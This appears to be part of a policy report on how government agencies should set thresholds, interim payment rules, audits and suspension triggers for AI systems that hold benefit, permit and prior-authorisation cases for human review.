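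Every threshold implies a price for delay, so an agency that refuses to set one still makes the trade-off. Suppose an agency holds for review every approval with less than a 95 percent chance of being right, and reviews take 20 days. With the costs used earlier, it is acting as if a day's wait costs an eligible applicant $3.16. If it holds everything below 99 percent, the implied price is negative, as if waiting benefited applicants. Montazerhodjat and Lo did a similar calculation for the FDA's usual standard. They found that a typical trial, with a 2.5 percent limit on the chance of passing an ineffective drug and a 90 percent chance of passing a good one, would be best for a disease milder than any of the 25 they studied.

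A more serious problem is that measuring harm in money understates the harm to poor people. Losing $300 is an annoyance to someone with savings but could leave someone else without food. One response is to weight losses more heavily for people with low incomes. If an extra dollar is worth five times as much to someone on $12,000 a year as to someone on $60,000, a $15 daily cost to the poorer person counts as $75. That lowers the 20-day threshold from 85 percent to 56 percent. But the weight of five is a moral judgement as well as an empirical one. Some wrong approvals also hurt poor people, who may have to pay the money back.

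The drug researchers measured lost health rather than money, so that a year of illness counts the same for rich and poor patients. Benefits agencies have no comparable scale for weeks without income, and building one would mean asking people what the wait did to them. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate the harm from each kind of error, with officials making the final decision. A board of people who have waited for benefits could do the same for the harm from delay. Applicants would want a low threshold, though, so the board should also include taxpayers and victims of identity theft.

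Finally, people may have rights that no calculation should override. A society might decide that nobody should wait more than ten days for a decision on basic income support, or that no computer, however accurate, should accuse someone of fraud without a human investigation. The formula can still help within such limits. If reviews never took more than ten days, the threshold in the example would rise from 85 percent to 91 percent, because each hold would do less harm. The agency could then check more of its doubtful cases, but only if it hired enough reviewers to meet the deadline.

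## What happens to people while their case is held

While a gate holds a case, the interim rule determines whether the applicant gets the full benefit, part of it or nothing. This rule can matter as much as the threshold, because the applicant bears the cost of the system's uncertainty if the agency pays nothing until a reviewer is free, while the public bears it if the agency pays in the meantime.

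In the earlier example, an applicant has an 80 percent chance of being eligible. A wrong approval costs $2,000, a review costs $40, and each day without money costs an eligible applicant $15. If the benefit is $500 a month, the agency could also pay it while the case is held. The table is based on the assumptions that these payments remove the harm of waiting and that the agency never recovers what it pays to ineligible people.

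| What the agency does | Average cost with a 20-day wait | Average cost with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the case and pays nothing | $280 | $760 |
| Approves the case without review | $400 | $400 |
| Holds the case and pays in the meantime | $107 | $240 |

Moving the threshold only switches a case between the first two rows. The third does less harm than either, because a reviewer still stops the wrong payments and eligible people aren't left without payment.

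A simple rule follows. If *b* is the daily benefit, *d* the daily holding cost and *p* the chance that the applicant is eligible, paying during the wait is better when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *d*)

In this example, the agency should pay anyone who is more than about 53 percent likely to qualify. This threshold is the same for a one-week wait and a one-year wait, because the length of the wait cancels out of the formula. The rule assumes that paying early attracts no extra false claims. A thief could collect two months of payments before anyone reviewed the case, so an agency would need to confirm identities first.

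### Pausing the consequences

In GovInsider, do Nascimento proposes a "safe-hold" rule. When an AI system refers a serious case to a person, benefits would continue and legal deadlines would pause until that person had reviewed it. Public safety cases that need immediate action would be exempt. Do Nascimento offers no results from an agency that has tried this, but US benefits law has used a similar idea for decades.

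In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, since a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability insurance before a hearing. It reasoned that eligibility did not depend on financial need and that the agency could later pay any benefits it had wrongly withheld. The evidence that slow decisions reduce disability applicants' later earnings suggests that back payments make up for less of the harm than the Court assumed, although that evidence concerns new applicants rather than people whose benefits were stopped.

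Congress has allowed people to keep their disability benefits while they appeal a decision that they have medically recovered. If they lose, they may have to repay what they received during the appeal. At $900 a month, a ten-month appeal could leave someone owing $9,000. The agency may waive the debt, but nobody can count on that, so a cautious person with a good case might turn the payments down.

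Pausing gives the agency a reason to hurry, because each day of delay costs it money. But it also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, which could lengthen the queue for everyone else.

A rule that continues payments and stops deadlines while a case is held works best when claimants already have an income to protect, as they did in California's freeze on unemployment payments. A new applicant whose automated approval is on hold has no payment to continue. Stopping the deadlines would still help by keeping the application from expiring in the queue, but the applicant would receive no money while waiting.

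### Paying before the decision

New applicants need a provisional grant instead. Supplemental Security Income, for example, can pay applicants with low incomes for up to six months before the final decision if staff find a high probability that they meet the definition of disability. Staff need no medical evidence for some obvious conditions, such as the amputation of a leg at the hip. They make these judgements themselves, without an AI gate.

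The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Medical Denial Rates for Presumptive Disability Determinations* (2015) followed the 422,178 people who received at least one provisional payment in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Nearly 90 percent later won their claims. The agency denied the other 42,960, or 10.2 percent, mostly on medical grounds. The inspectors did not count denials that were later reversed on appeal, so the true error rate for provisional payments was probably lower.

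The agency paid about $74 million to people it later refused, or about $195 for each person who received early payments and qualified. If the payments spared each of those qualifying people 60 days without income, the scheme was worthwhile as long as each day without income would have done more than $3.25 of harm.

The average varies widely by condition. The figures below cover payments approved by the state offices that assess disability, which made about nine in ten of these decisions.

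| Condition | Share later refused on medical grounds |
|---|---|
| Drug dependence | 80.3% |
| Alcohol dependence | 66.5% |
| Asthma | 24.0% |
| Learning disorder | 22.9% |
| Epilepsy | 22.1% |
| All conditions | 8.5% |

The inspectors criticised high refusal rates, and paying people provisionally for drug dependence looks like a mistake. It is less clear that paying asthma claimants provisionally was one. About three-quarters of them met the medical criteria, well above the 53 percent in the example, so paying them early may have done more good than harm.

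Limiting provisional payments to a short list of conditions does not guarantee accuracy. Local Social Security offices had much less discretion than state offices and could grant these payments for only 15 severe conditions that staff could see or easily confirm. Yet the agency later denied benefits to 12.4 percent of their recipients, compared with 10 percent of those the state offices chose. HIV infection and low birth weight accounted for most of the money local offices paid to people who turned out not to qualify medically.

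Provisional payments can also run out too soon. *SSA’s OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025), by NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, reports that the average disability claim took 121 days in fiscal 2019 and 219 days in fiscal 2023. Someone who began receiving payments on the first day of a 219-day wait would lose them about five weeks before the decision. The limit on these payments was longer than the average wait in fiscal 2019 but shorter than it by fiscal 2023, though people with obvious disabilities may get faster decisions.

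The payments reached only 14.4 percent of the people who eventually won Supplemental Security Income in the period the inspectors studied.

#### Temporary health coverage

US hospitals can give uninsured patients temporary Medicaid coverage after a brief check of their circumstances, but patients then have to file a full application to stay covered. Wang, Arnow and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid Enrollment After Hospital Presumptive Eligibility in the Emergency Department*, followed 585,693 patients in California who received this coverage in an emergency department between 2016 and 2021 and then went home. Only 37.1 percent enrolled in Medicaid within six months. Men, Hispanic patients, people who preferred to speak Spanish and people who came on a weekend were less likely to enrol.

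*Hospital Presumptive Eligibility Results in Massive Medicaid Fraud, New Study Shows*, from the advocacy group Foundation for Government Accountability, uses a similar figure as evidence of fraud. It reports that the authorities verified the eligibility of only 30 percent of the people whom hospitals judged eligible in 2018. But the other 70 percent includes people who never completed an application. Someone who got a few stitches, went home and forgot the form may have been eligible, so neither figure measures how often hospitals were wrong.

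The temporary coverage protects the patient from one bill, but an unfinished application can leave them uninsured for the follow-up appointment. Access also depends on where the patient lives. According to *State-Level Variability in Hospital Presumptive Eligibility Programs*, every state offers the coverage to children and pregnant women. Among the states that have not extended Medicaid to more low-income adults, only one in ten offers it to adults aged 19 to 64 in general.

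### When the money has to be paid back

A provisional payment shifts the financial risk of an uncertain case from the applicant to the public only if the applicant can keep the money. Social Security does not ask people to repay provisional disability payments when it refuses their claims on medical grounds. Of the $74 million it provisionally paid to people it later refused, $67.7 million went to people refused on those grounds. People refused for other reasons, such as too much income or savings, had to repay the remaining $6.3 million.

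The UK's advances on Universal Credit, by contrast, are loans, which the government takes back out of later payments even if the claimant was eligible from the start. An advance prevents a crisis in the first weeks, but the wait still leaves the claimant with smaller payments later. If the advance is worth one month's benefit and is repaid over two years, each monthly payment falls by about 4 percent. The advance itself can also be delayed, because the fraud model described earlier screens requests for advances.

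Recovering money can hurt people long after the mistake. In 2022, the Social Security Administration sent an extra payment to the son of a woman named Smith. She noticed the error and returned $841 at a local office. Two years later, she had two receipts but was still getting collection notices, according to WFDD, a public radio station in North Carolina. An agency that makes interim payments and recovers them later would rely on the same kind of collection system, though this extra payment was an ordinary error.

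That system recovers only part of what people owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs* reports that the agency recovered $4.9 billion in fiscal 2023 and ended the year with $23 billion uncollected. In May 2026 the agency's inspector general found that it often spent more pursuing small overpayments than it recovered, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report*. An agency that wrote off small provisional payments made in good faith might therefore lose little money, and applicants could accept the payments without fear of a debt.

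### Approval by default

Under some permit laws, an application is approved automatically if the agency misses its deadline. California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 generally gives a local government 60 days to decide on a development project that is exempt from environmental review. If it does nothing in that time, the project can be treated as approved, provided the public had notice. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 sets a similar default for businesses that need a licence, with exceptions for reasons of public interest. France has treated two months of official silence as acceptance since 2014, with a long list of exceptions. The Netherlands dropped automatic approval for building and environmental permits in January 2024.

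These laws give the agency a strong reason to decide on time. WISeR, the Medicare pilot, had no such default, so when a contractor missed its target, the patient kept waiting.

Agencies can meet the deadline without doing what the law intended. A planner with an unfinished file on day 59 can refuse it, and the applicant then has to appeal or start again. The planner can also ask the applicant to withdraw and resubmit, or find the application incomplete so that the deadline period never begins. In Seattle, most applicants had to resubmit at least once before their plans counted as complete, so a deadline that began only after the last round would have missed much of the wait. It is unclear how often officials refuse sound applications just to meet a deadline. The time these laws save is also hard to measure, because a city that sets tight limits may already have been quick.

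Approving cases by default at a deadline is also a safety problem, because the cases that have waited longest may well be the complicated ones that most need review. Suppose a gate refers 150 cases a day to staff who can review 125 and work through them in order. With a deadline of 30 working days, the queue grows for about 150 working days. After that, one case in six is approved without review, and everyone else waits nearly 30 working days. If the agency instead approved the 25 least doubtful cases without review each morning, staff would review just as many cases and hardly anyone would wait.

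Approval by default would be especially risky for benefits. If California had approved unemployment claims by default after 21 days during the pandemic, many honest people would have received money sooner, but the criminals filing false claims could have got them approved just by keeping the office busy for three weeks.

Approval by default is much easier to defend for a sign or a garden shed, since an inspector can order changes afterwards. It may still be worth less than a signed permit, because a bank might not lend against it and a neighbour might challenge it in court.

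### Letting software approve but not refuse

Under approve-only automation, a system may approve applications by itself but must send the rest to a person. Mississippi's Medicaid programme does something like this for medicines, using fixed rules and no AI. According to the Mississippi Division of Medicaid's *Pharmacy Prior Authorization (PA) Requests* (2026), the programme received 1,086,256 requests in 2025. Its claims system approved 87.7 percent automatically, without the doctor or pharmacy having to ask.

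That left 133,743 requests, of which the programme approved 60,322, or 45 percent. Those patients had sound requests that the automatic rules had not approved. Automation also left reviewers with more refusals and other failures than approvals, even though about 93 percent of all requests succeeded. A reviewer who gets used to that might start to treat every held case as suspect.

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision. Insurers can still use software to help approve requests quickly. The ban on delay matters because a law against automated denials alone would let an insurer leave difficult requests in a queue for months. But it may be hard to show that software caused a delay when the immediate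 cause was a shortage of reviewers.

Oklahoma's part of the WISeR pilot has the same design. According to the trade publication HIT Consultant, the contractor there, Humata Health, uses AI that can only approve requests, and any it cannot approve immediately go to a human. This protects patients from an automated refusal, but they may still wait for an answer, like the Oklahoma farmer in Tahir's account who had to come back a month later for an injection.

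#### Social Security's fast lane

The Social Security Administration has used a predictive model to speed up disability claims since 2006, first around Boston and then nationally from February 2008. According to the agency's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the model identifies claims that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is readily available. Staff handle those claims first. This is a milder form of approve-only automation, because the model can move a claim forward but a person still decides whether to grant it.

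The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) examined 575 of the 40,432 claims that the model selected between March and September 2008. Staff approved 93 percent of the 575. Decisions took 18 days on average, while the Social Security Administration (2009) put the usual wait at three to four months. The inspectors thought the model had been right to select the 38 claims that staff did not approve, given what the applicants had first reported.

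In 2010 the agency also let examiners approve adult fast-track claims without a medical consultant's agreement, according to a press release that Disabled World (2010) republished. This removed a human check only for approvals.

The main limitation was that the model selected only about 3.3 percent of new claims in late 2008. Everyone else stayed in the ordinary queue and may have waited slightly longer. If 4 claims in every 100 move from a 110-day wait to a 15-day wait, and the same staff do the same amount of work, the other 96 wait about four days longer on average. That is a small delay to accept for getting money to people with advanced cancer sooner, but it would grow if fast-tracked claims took a larger share of the staff's time.

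Some fast decisions could not bring earlier payments, because disability insurance pays nothing during its five-month waiting period. Of the 303 people in the sample who had claimed only that benefit, 120 were in the first three months of the period or had not reached it. The inspectors recommended giving priority to people who could be paid at once, but the agency declined, citing cost and policy reasons. Even with very fast decisions, 46 of the 537 people approved died before their payments could start.

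A later model did a similar job for cases at the hearing stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that it predicted awards in 10 percent of cases, when the usual rate was 2.5 to 3 percent. If the model had been able to grant benefits, most of those awards could have been wrong. Because it only changed the order of the queue, and staff did not tell the judges its predictions, the mistakes delayed other applicants somewhat but did not decide anyone's case.

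Priority processing also depends on staff noticing who qualifies. An inspector general audited 180 applications that could qualify for priority, through the model or several other routes, and found that the agency had handled 96 percent properly. Government Executive reported that the agency's monitoring missed the rest, and those applicants waited longer.

### A gate that was meant to fail open

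An AI gate needs a rule for when its software stops working. Like an electronic door lock in a power cut, it can fail open and let everyone through, or fail closed and let no one through.

Innovaccer, the WISeR contractor for Ohio, planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready. It blamed the software's delay on changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time to test the system with doctors. In a document published by EFF, the company wrote that since CMS would not postpone the launch, "auto-affirming is the only path available".

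This was a sensible choice in principle, because Medicare had mostly been paying for these services without advance approval, and a few more weeks of that would have changed little. Later figures give a rough idea of how many unjustified treatments automatic approval would have let through. Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation to Ohio doctors in August, reports that the company was by then approving about 80 percent of cases. If it would have refused the rest, and every refusal was correct, about one in five automatically approved treatments would have been unjustified.

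It is unclear how far Innovaccer carried out the plan, and Ohio patients did not benefit from easier approval because the company's portal was not working and doctors had trouble submitting requests. CMS told doctors in states without a working portal to go through the regional companies that process Medicare claims, and warned that this could take more than three days. CMS could have avoided this delay by suspending the request requirement in Ohio until the portal worked.

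Paperwork was still slowing cases in August. Innovaccer had logged 45,000 cases since May, far more than it expected, and was waiting for medical records on about 15 percent. It was getting 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70 percent of them from people asking what had happened to a request. The company planned to start exempting some doctors from the checks in early 2027.

### Matching the rule to the harm

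An agency choosing an interim rule has to ask which harm it could undo later, that of a wrong approval or that of a delay. The table shows when each design makes most sense.

| Design | Wrong approvals | Delay | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause adverse consequences | Mostly reversible, because payments can stop after the review | Hard to reverse, because the person already depends on the benefit | A disability benefit that the agency proposes to end |
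| Provisional grant | Limited in size, though the money is often gone for good | Hard to reverse, because the applicant has no other income or cannot postpone treatment | A new claim from someone who is probably eligible |
| Approval by default | Reversible through a later inspection | Partly reversible, but costly if the agency has no deadline | A permit for a sign or a garden shed |
| Approve-only automation | Rare, or cheap to correct | Hard to reverse for people with clear cases, and still a risk for everyone the software cannot approve | A routine prescription that meets fixed criteria |

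## How to audit a gate

An agency that runs a gate needs to know how many sound cases it holds and how many unsound ones it releases. It can't get either number from its ordinary records, because staff usually find out whether a case is sound only if they examine it.

### The selective labels problem

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer for a case, such as whether an applicant was eligible, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017, and traces a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, to at least 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they never count the illnesses they missed in everyone else.

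*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up. Child protection hotlines have the same problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the outcome is known only for the reports that staff decide to take further.

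Selective labels can hide both kinds of error at a gate. In the earlier example, the gate held 200 of 1,000 approvals and caught 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If the agency checks only held cases, it finds those 40 and has no evidence of the 10 it released. If the model deteriorates and the gate starts releasing 60 wrong approvals instead of 10, the agency's records might look the same.

An audit can miss false blocks when applicants give up. Suppose a gate holds 200 claims, 160 of them sound, and 30 people with sound claims withdraw while they wait. Reviewers approve the other 130 sound claims, refuse the 40 unsound ones and close the 30 that were withdrawn. If the agency counts the closed cases as rightly stopped, it will conclude that 35 percent of its holds were justified, when the true figure is 20 percent.

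The cases an agency released may be a poor guide to the error rate among the cases it held. If the gate holds everything below 85 percent confidence, there are no released cases at 80 percent to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also warns that human decision makers may know things that the algorithm doesn't. If a caseworker releases some low-scoring cases after reading a convincing letter from an employer, those cases are probably sounder than the ones still held at the same score.

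Benefits agencies have one advantage over courts: whether or not the agency paid, an auditor can often establish if someone was eligible by checking payslips and interviewing the applicant. An agency willing to fund this work can therefore obtain much of the missing information.

### Rechecking released, held and refused cases

To measure both errors, an auditor can draw separate random samples of cases the gate released, held cases that reviewers approved, held cases that reviewers refused, and held cases that applicants abandoned. The auditor should decide each case without seeing the AI's score or the first reviewer's decision, because either could bias the result. Drawing the samples after the original decisions also helps, because staff then can't take special care over cases they know someone will check.

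The sample does not have to be large. If an auditor rechecks *n* cases and finds that a share *p* are sound, the 95 percent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose the auditor rechecks 400 held cases and finds that 55 percent are legitimate, about the same share as in California's freeze on unemployment claims. The margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 50 and 60 percent. Halving that margin would take 1,600 cases.

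The margin of error is much wider for small groups. If only 40 of the 400 applicants have irregular incomes, the margin for them is about 15 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most unfair differences. The auditor can sample more people from that group, then give each of them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

Errors among released cases should be rarer. If an auditor checks 300 released cases and finds no errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If 1 percent of releases were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain none of them only about one time in 20.

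Many mistakes can go undetected even when a sample is clean. An agency that releases 200,000 cases a year with a 1 percent error rate makes 2,000 wrong approvals, which would cost $4 million at $2,000 each. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the upper limit doubles to about 2 percent. And a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including a defect that occurs once in 10,000 cases, so a city can't rely on it to find rare but deadly faults in building plans.

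### Releasing some held cases at random

Rechecks work badly for people who gave up, because many of them will not answer an auditor either. In a random release audit, the agency releases a small random share of the cases it would have held and follows them up. Because the selection is random, the released cases should resemble the held ones.

Suppose a gate selects 2,000 approvals for review. The agency releases 400 of them at random, checks them fully afterwards and finds that 80 percent of the applicants were eligible. It holds the other 1,600 as usual and ends up paying 68 percent. About 80 percent of the held applicants should have been eligible too, so the gate and its reviewers probably kept around 190 eligible people from getting their benefit, because some gave up and reviewers wrongly refused others. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the gap would understate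 the loss if reviewers also approved some ineligible people.

With the costs used earlier, releasing a case that is 80 percent likely to be sound costs $120 more on average than holding it for 20 days. Releasing 400 such cases at random would therefore cost about $48,000 more than holding them, plus the cost of follow-up. If the wait were 60 days, releasing them would do less harm than holding them.

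This kind of audit is suitable only where a wrong release does little harm and the agency can reverse it. A city could randomly release doubtful applications for garden sheds, but not doubtful fire-safety plans. An agency should never release automated refusals or fraud accusations at random, because they would take effect without a person checking them.

Random releases can also attract fraud. If a false claim costs $10 to file and pays $2,000, a 5 percent chance of release is worth $100 to a thief. The agency should confirm identities before it selects claims at random, and stop payments quickly when a claim fails a follow-up check.

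If an agency can't release cases on purpose, differences between reviewers may provide some of the same information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that similar cases often go to different decision makers more or less at random, much as disability applicants happened to get a fast or slow examiner. A case that one reviewer blocks might have gone through with another. Comparing reviewers requires no extra releases, but it fails if supervisors give the hardest cases to the strictest reviewers, and it provides little information about cases that every reviewer would block.

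### Unemployment insurance audits its refusals

US states already audit both payments and refusals of unemployment insurance, although the audits were designed for ordinary claims rather than AI gates. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, states audit about 24,000 cases a year through the Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme. The ten states with the smallest workloads each sample 360 cases, and the others each sample 480.

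States also draw random samples of refusals every week, as described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. They draw separate samples for people refused because of their past earnings, how they lost their job, or other reasons, such as not looking for work. *Workers Denied*, a National Employment Law Project brief (O'Rourke, 2025), puts the target at 150 or more cases of each type per state each year. Auditors start with the case file, then conduct new interviews and collect new evidence.

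O'Rourke reports that between 9 and 19 percent of refusals were improper over the past ten years. In 2023, 11.3 percent of refusals based on past earnings were improper, or roughly 161,000 of about 1.43 million. States had corrected some of these before the audit, and the Department of Labor publishes a separate rate that excludes them. An agency with an AI gate could usefully publish both rates to show how often it wrongly refuses people and how many of those mistakes remain uncorrected.

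State results are less precise. California's rate for the same kind of refusal was 25.6 percent and Georgia's was 34.8 percent, but each rate came from fewer than 150 cases, so the margin of error is seven or eight points. Both states were clearly worse than the national average, but the samples are too small to show which was worse.

Auditors also have to distinguish a faulty process from a wrong result. In California, auditors found an error in 97 percent of earnings-based refusals. In most of these cases, the state had mishandled a required second check of the person's wages over a different period, but the refusal was still correct.

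The audits have two gaps that matter for a gate. They examine only the original reason for the refusal and exclude withdrawn claims, according to a sample report form, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report*. The sample therefore omits anyone who withdraws a claim during a long hold.

The official improper payment rate also leaves out improper refusals, because it adds up only overpayments and underpayments. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments for 2025 at 12.65 percent (about $4.6 billion) and underpayments at 0.50 percent (about $179 million). Nobody regularly estimates how much money improper refusals cost workers. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that put the loss at over 3 percent of regular benefits. At that rate, the loss in 2025 would have been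 more than $1 billion, about six times the official underpayments, but a pilot from 1998 is weak evidence for today.

### Food assistance puts a price on one kind of error

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, also audits random samples, and the results are about to cost states a lot of money. Its payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by total benefits paid, ignoring errors of $58 or less for eligible households. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, announced a national rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, equivalent to $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

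The federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Starting in October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 will require states to pay a share that depends on their error rate.

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with payment error rates above 13.33 percent can temporarily avoid paying. In *Paying for Payment Errors*, an American Enterprise Institute study, Corinth (2026) calculates that California could save $3.8 billion over two years by cutting its rate from 10.93 percent to below 6 percent.

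The samples are too small for such sharp divisions. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out that the average standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95 percent confidence interval covers 4.4 points, while the two middle bands are only 2 points wide. A state could improve its work and still pay more because of an unlucky sample. An older set of SNAP penalties, which remains in force, allows for this uncertainty by penalising a state only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 105 percent of the national rate for two years in a row.

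The payment error rate also leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses. USDA measures refusals separately, with a "case and procedural error rate". USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.8 percent for fiscal 2024, with state rates from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia. Magesh and colleagues describe 44 percent of SNAP refusals as incorrect, but the measure includes procedural faults such as inadequate notices, so the share of refused applicants who were eligible could be much lower. That share does not affect how much the state has to pay under the new law.

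#### What the penalty rewards

The penalty rewards states for refusing some households but not others. Corinth shows that adding a household lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. A state with a 10 percent error rate would lower it by enrolling a pensioner whose payments are likely to be 2 percent wrong, but would raise it by enrolling a family with changing work shifts whose payments are likely to be 20 percent wrong, even if the family is eligible.

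The formula also weights underpayments more heavily. If a household should get $300, paying $400 is an error of 25 percent of the amount paid, while paying $200 is an error of 50 percent. States therefore have a reason to be generous with the amount but wary of households that are hard to verify. Those households are the most likely to get a low confidence score, so a state that set an AI gate to minimise its payment error rate would probably hold too many of them.

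#### How states have responded

The best evidence of how states have responded comes from a survey that the Urban Institute ran in May and June 2026 with the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents the agencies that run SNAP. Thirty-nine states replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 15 had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time to concentrate on accuracy. Sixteen used tools that flag high-risk cases for additional review, and another 15 were considering them. Twenty had reduced or planned to reduce their reliance on applicants' statements without supporting documents.

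One would expect this shift away from timeliness if payment errors cost money and delays do not. But the survey did not measure waiting times, so it cannot show how much longer anyone waited or whether the extra reviews held up payments. Many states were also hiring or training staff, which could make decisions faster and more accurate.

It is less clear that the penalty has pushed eligible people out. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. CBPP (2026), a think tank that opposes the cost shift, says some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. Corinth tested this by comparing states with different incentives. The number of households fell by an average of 10.3 percent in states with the most to gain from cutting their error rates, or 9.0 percent without Arizona. It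 fell by 7.0 percent in states that already had low error rates and 7.2 percent in states with rates high enough to postpone the charge. The differences were not statistically significant.

This comparison would miss a response that was equally strong in every state. The same law extended work requirements and removed some refugees' eligibility, so the national fall can't be attributed to the penalty. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the penalty has shifted some agencies' attention from speed to accuracy. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by penalizing wrongful refusals and late decisions too.

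### What to publish

Few governments collect the information needed to judge their gates. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that only 10 of 36 member countries measured the effects of government AI and only eight had a feedback or complaint mechanism. Half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of likely savings, and 11 audited systems after introducing them. The figures leave out the United States and Germany and cover 2023 and 2024, so practice may have improved since.

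In GovInsider, do Nascimento proposes a dashboard for agencies to monitor their own review queues. The table adapts that proposal, adds the results of random rechecks, and lists some ways an agency or vendor could make each number look better than it should.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate, by group and type of case | Who has to wait for a person | Have the software report higher confidence, so that fewer cases qualify for review |
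| Median and 90th-percentile wait | The typical wait and the start of the slowest tenth | Start the clock only when the file is "complete", or count an automatic letter as a response |
| Age of the oldest open case | Cases missing from averages of finished work | Close old cases and ask people to reapply |
| Reversal rate | How often reviewers change the AI's decision | Approve the AI's suggestions without reading the files |
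| Withdrawals and repeat referrals | People who gave up or had to start again | Record withdrawals as successful fraud prevention |
| Errors found in random rechecks | False blocks and false releases | Choose easy cases, or warn staff which cases are in the sample |

Agencies should publish these figures together, because improving one by cheating often makes another worse. Reviewers who approve everything will shorten the queue, but random rechecks should then find more errors. The New Mexico Health Care Authority already does something similar in its monthly *SNAP Performance Report*, which covers payment accuracy, procedural errors and timeliness.

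The age of the oldest open case matters because the median and 90th percentile waiting times often include only finished cases. Suppose reviewers finish 80 of 100 cases within ten days and have not started the other 20 after two months. The 90th percentile for finished cases is at most ten days, even though a fifth of the applicants have waited two months.

A low reversal rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. Independently rechecking the same cases can distinguish between the two.

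#### Testing the queue before launch

Do Nascimento also suggests a 30-day trial before a service goes live, using past cases or running the AI alongside the existing process. This would give an early estimate of how many cases the gate would refer and whether the agency has enough reviewers. The trial should compare referrals with capacity rather than rely on waiting times, because an overloaded queue can look normal for its first month. The trial can't measure how many people would give up, because the gate doesn't delay anyone during it.

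### Setting triggers in advance

An agency should decide before launch how old a held case may get and what will happen when one reaches that limit, because publishing a long wait doesn't shorten it.

The longest justifiable waits calculated earlier can be a starting point for setting the maximum age of a hold. They ranged from 30 days for a case that is 80 percent likely to be sound to about four days for one that is 95 percent likely, so a single maximum would be too long for some cases and too short for others.

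The agency should also act before a case reaches its limit. It can predict how long a new case will wait by dividing the number of open cases by the number that reviewers finish each day. In the overloaded agency described earlier, 150 cases a day go to staff who can review 125. The predicted wait reaches five working days after 25 working days, and ten after 50. If managers act only once a case has been in the queue for ten working days, they act ten working days later, when the backlog has grown from 1,250 cases to 1,500.

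An agency of that size might use triggers like these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The predicted wait passes 5 working days | Move staff to reviews or pay overtime |
| The predicted wait passes 10 working days | Release the least doubtful approvals until the queue shrinks |
| Several cases pass the maximum age | Decide those cases at once and suspend the gate for similar ones |
| Rechecks find too many errors among released cases | Hold more cases, or stop automatic approvals |

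At the second trigger, the agency has 1,250 open cases. If it cuts referrals from 150 to 75 a day, reviewers can clear the backlog in 25 working days.

The agency also has to specify what "suspend" means. For a gate on automated approvals, it could mean letting the approvals take effect and checking them later. For fraud flags, it could mean paying flagged claims as usual. But if the gate holds automated refusals, letting them take effect without review would harm applicants because of the agency's backlog. The agency should instead stop issuing automated refusals and keep paying people until a human reviewer has checked their cases.

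Small audits can set off false alarms. If an auditor finds nine errors in 300 released cases, the estimated error rate is 3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 5.6 percent. If the errors are easy to reverse, an agency with a 2 percent limit might reasonably check more cases before making the gate stricter for everyone. If the errors could kill someone, it should tighten the gate first and collect more data afterwards.

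### Who should be able to suspend it

The service manager is well placed to move staff and make small changes to the threshold. A senior official outside the team that runs the gate should also be able to suspend it, and should answer for both delays and wrong approvals. Someone judged only on fraud losses will tend to keep the gate closed, while judging them only on speed will tend to make them open it too far. Whoever holds the power to suspend the gate needs to be able to act on a pattern across cases, unlike the Michigan judges, who could clear only one person at a time while MiDAS generated accusations against others.

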